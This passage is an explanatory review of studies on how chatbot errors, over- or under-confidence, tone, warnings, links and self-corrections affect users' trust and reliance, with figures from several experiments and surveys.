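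To test whether distrust spreads, the researchers mixed trivia with mathematics and put confident errors in only one subject. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the subject with the errors and by 0.53 cents on the other, so more than half of the effect carried over. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that errors reduce trust in other answers. Some carry-over is reasonable if the system's accuracy on one subject is related to its accuracy on the other.

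Too little confidence also reduced participants' bets and earnings. After five correct answers given with only 10% to 40% confidence, bets fell less than after five confident errors. But participants then earned 4.2 cents per answer, close to the 4.0 cents after confident errors and well below the control group's 5.2. A chatbot that hedges on correct answers may therefore harm its users almost as much as one that is sometimes confidently wrong.

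### Conversations with an unreliable chatbot

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested trust in real conversations with language models. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, half of them about physics. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how much participants still relied on it.

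The 123 students in the first experiment saw the correct answer after each conversation, but participants in the second did not. Across the experiments with this feedback, people followed the chatbot that had always been right 67% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without feedback, the chatbot that had always been right persuaded people 38% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 48%, a difference that Jones and colleagues do not treat as real.

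Even with feedback, a mixed record had only a limited effect on the chatbot's influence. In the first experiment, a chatbot that had been right every time shifted people's confidence about 14 points further than one that had been right half the time, but it did not persuade significantly more people to adopt its answer.

A 15% error rate would be much harder to notice than a 50% one. If errors were independent and each user asked one question in each of four conversations, 52% of users would encounter no errors (0.85 to the fourth power). None of these experiments tested a chatbot that was wrong 15% of the time, and an experiment that did would need many more conversations per person.

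A good record can also make a later error more convincing. In the first experiment, chatbots that had been right in all four earlier conversations still persuaded people of false answers in the fifth. That result comes from only 24 people, but users could plausibly miss a mostly accurate model's rare mistakes for the same reason.

In another experiment, people followed chatbot advisers 83% of the time and human ones 65%. This seems consistent with Dietvorst and colleagues' studies of algorithm aversion, in which people in the control groups also had more confidence in the model than in the human before they saw any results. In both sets of experiments, trust in the machine started high and fell when people saw it fail. Jones and colleagues found little sign that trust grew when the chatbot was right.

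### Errors that people miss

People without feedback have to judge an answer by its text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well 301 people could do this with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o. Each participant read 40 questions and a model's answer to each, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own probabilities, which participants could not see.

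People overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. They were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's own probability was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. The participants' estimates were higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models therefore had useful information about their own errors that was missing from their explanations.

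Longer explanations made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Participants did about as well across the models with a nine-word answer that gave no reasons.

These models are old, and the researchers picked questions that the models answered correctly only 50% to 63% of the time. The same confidence would be less misplaced in a model that is right 85% of the time. But a more accurate model's remaining errors are not necessarily easier to spot, and readers who rarely see an error get little practice in finding one.

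Tone also matters, but the evidence on its effect conflicts. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State study in which people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports that a warm tone made people agree more often with wrong answers. But *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* (Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin) reports that politeness made people less likely to fall for errors in a difficult quiz. All three results could be right, because a chatbot can be polite without being warm.

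### What people say about errors

What people say in surveys about how errors affect their trust may not match what they do. Of the roughly 200 people surveyed in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust in language models, 20% reported a small loss of trust, and 31% reported a large one. Some in the last group learned about hallucinations only from an example in the survey, so their answers describe a first reaction. Other respondents said their trust depended on what they were asking, and one said they would never trust ChatGPT on important questions in an unfamiliar field.

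People's reactions also depend on the kind of error. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, sorted users' comments after different mistakes. After errors the study classed as hallucinations, 17.5% of comments expressed a complete or future loss of trust, compared with 9.2% after other factual errors. Users said they would change how they used AI in 15.5% of comments after hallucinations and 8.7% after other factual errors, but no one checked whether they did.

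Errors in AI news answers can also damage trust in the news outlet named beside them. According to heise online's *European Broadcasting Union*, 42% of adults surveyed said they trust the original outlet less if the AI answer contains errors, and more than a third of British adults trust AI summaries. *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* (Ponsford, 2025) gives more results from the BBC's survey of 2,000 people in the UK. When asked who should be responsible, 36% said AI providers should ensure the accuracy of answers, and 23% said news providers should be responsible for content associated with their name. On another question, 35% agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news.

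People can thus say they have lost trust in an outlet that made no mistake. A survey cannot show whether they would then stop reading it, and many would never find out that the AI answer was wrong. The same caution applies to Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, in which 43% of UK adults said they would be more likely to trust the use of AI in news if someone checked the output.

People are using chatbots more despite their known errors. *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries and found that weekly use of generative AI had risen from 18% to 34% in a year. The report describes trust in AI search answers as "moderate and conditional". The growth in use suggests that people who report losing trust in chatbots seldom give them up altogether. It is not evidence of growing trust, because people can use a tool that they only half trust.

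People's checking habits also differ widely. Yazan and colleagues gave people a chatbot and fact-checking tools, and found that some always checked its answers and others never did. The difference came mainly from the users, not the chatbot. Someone who never checks will miss most errors on unfamiliar subjects, so they have little reason to become more careful.

### Doubt, warnings and links

An intervention helps only if it makes people reject more wrong answers without rejecting as many right ones. Steyvers and colleagues tested explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". People's confidence followed the wording closely. When the researchers kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's own probability, people's estimates were closer to the truth and separated right answers from wrong ones better.

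However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge and had to choose an option whether or not they trusted the model. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. People can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one. Outside an experiment, they can look it up, so the wording may be more useful there.

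Some evidence supports general warnings. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people genuine answers and answers with minor or major hallucinations. A warning lowered belief in the hallucinated text but not in the genuine text. The warning probably made readers look more closely, which helps when they can recognise the error but is unlikely to help with an obscure fact, such as a village councillor's birthplace.

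The evidence on links and other ways to check is mixed. McVerry reports that verification options made people more sceptical of the conversational chatbot. Yazan and colleagues found that people kept relying on the chatbot even when they could check it, although those who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 16 people thought aloud while they used ChatGPT to answer questions. Their confidence fell when they saw broken links, disreputable sources or ChatGPT changing its answer. But between the two parts of the study, participants changed their own answers in only three of 47 cases, while their confidence rose in 19 and fell in eight. The study was too small for statistical conclusions, but it shows how someone can lose confidence in an answer and still keep it.

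A more active approach is to give people reasons to doubt an answer when they trust the system too much. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a language model gave advice and adapted its explanations to each user's current trust. Users with high trust saw an argument for a different answer, if the model had produced one, and users with low trust saw an argument for the recommended answer. Among high-trust users, over-reliance (following wrong advice) fell from 56.4% to 42.4%. Among low-trust users, under-reliance (rejecting right advice) fell from 65.1% to 44.4%. Both improvements are large, but over-reliance remained common among high-trust users. The method also requires a measure of each user's trust, which an ordinary chatbot doesn't have.

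The source of a correction affects how much trust a chatbot loses after an error. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) compared corrections from a chatbot called Drew with corrections from a web page or an expert chatbot. All of them changed people's beliefs about equally well, but Drew kept its credibility intact only when it corrected itself. Keeping that trust is good for users if the chatbot is otherwise reliable, but a chatbot that corrected only one in ten of its errors could keep more trust than it deserved.
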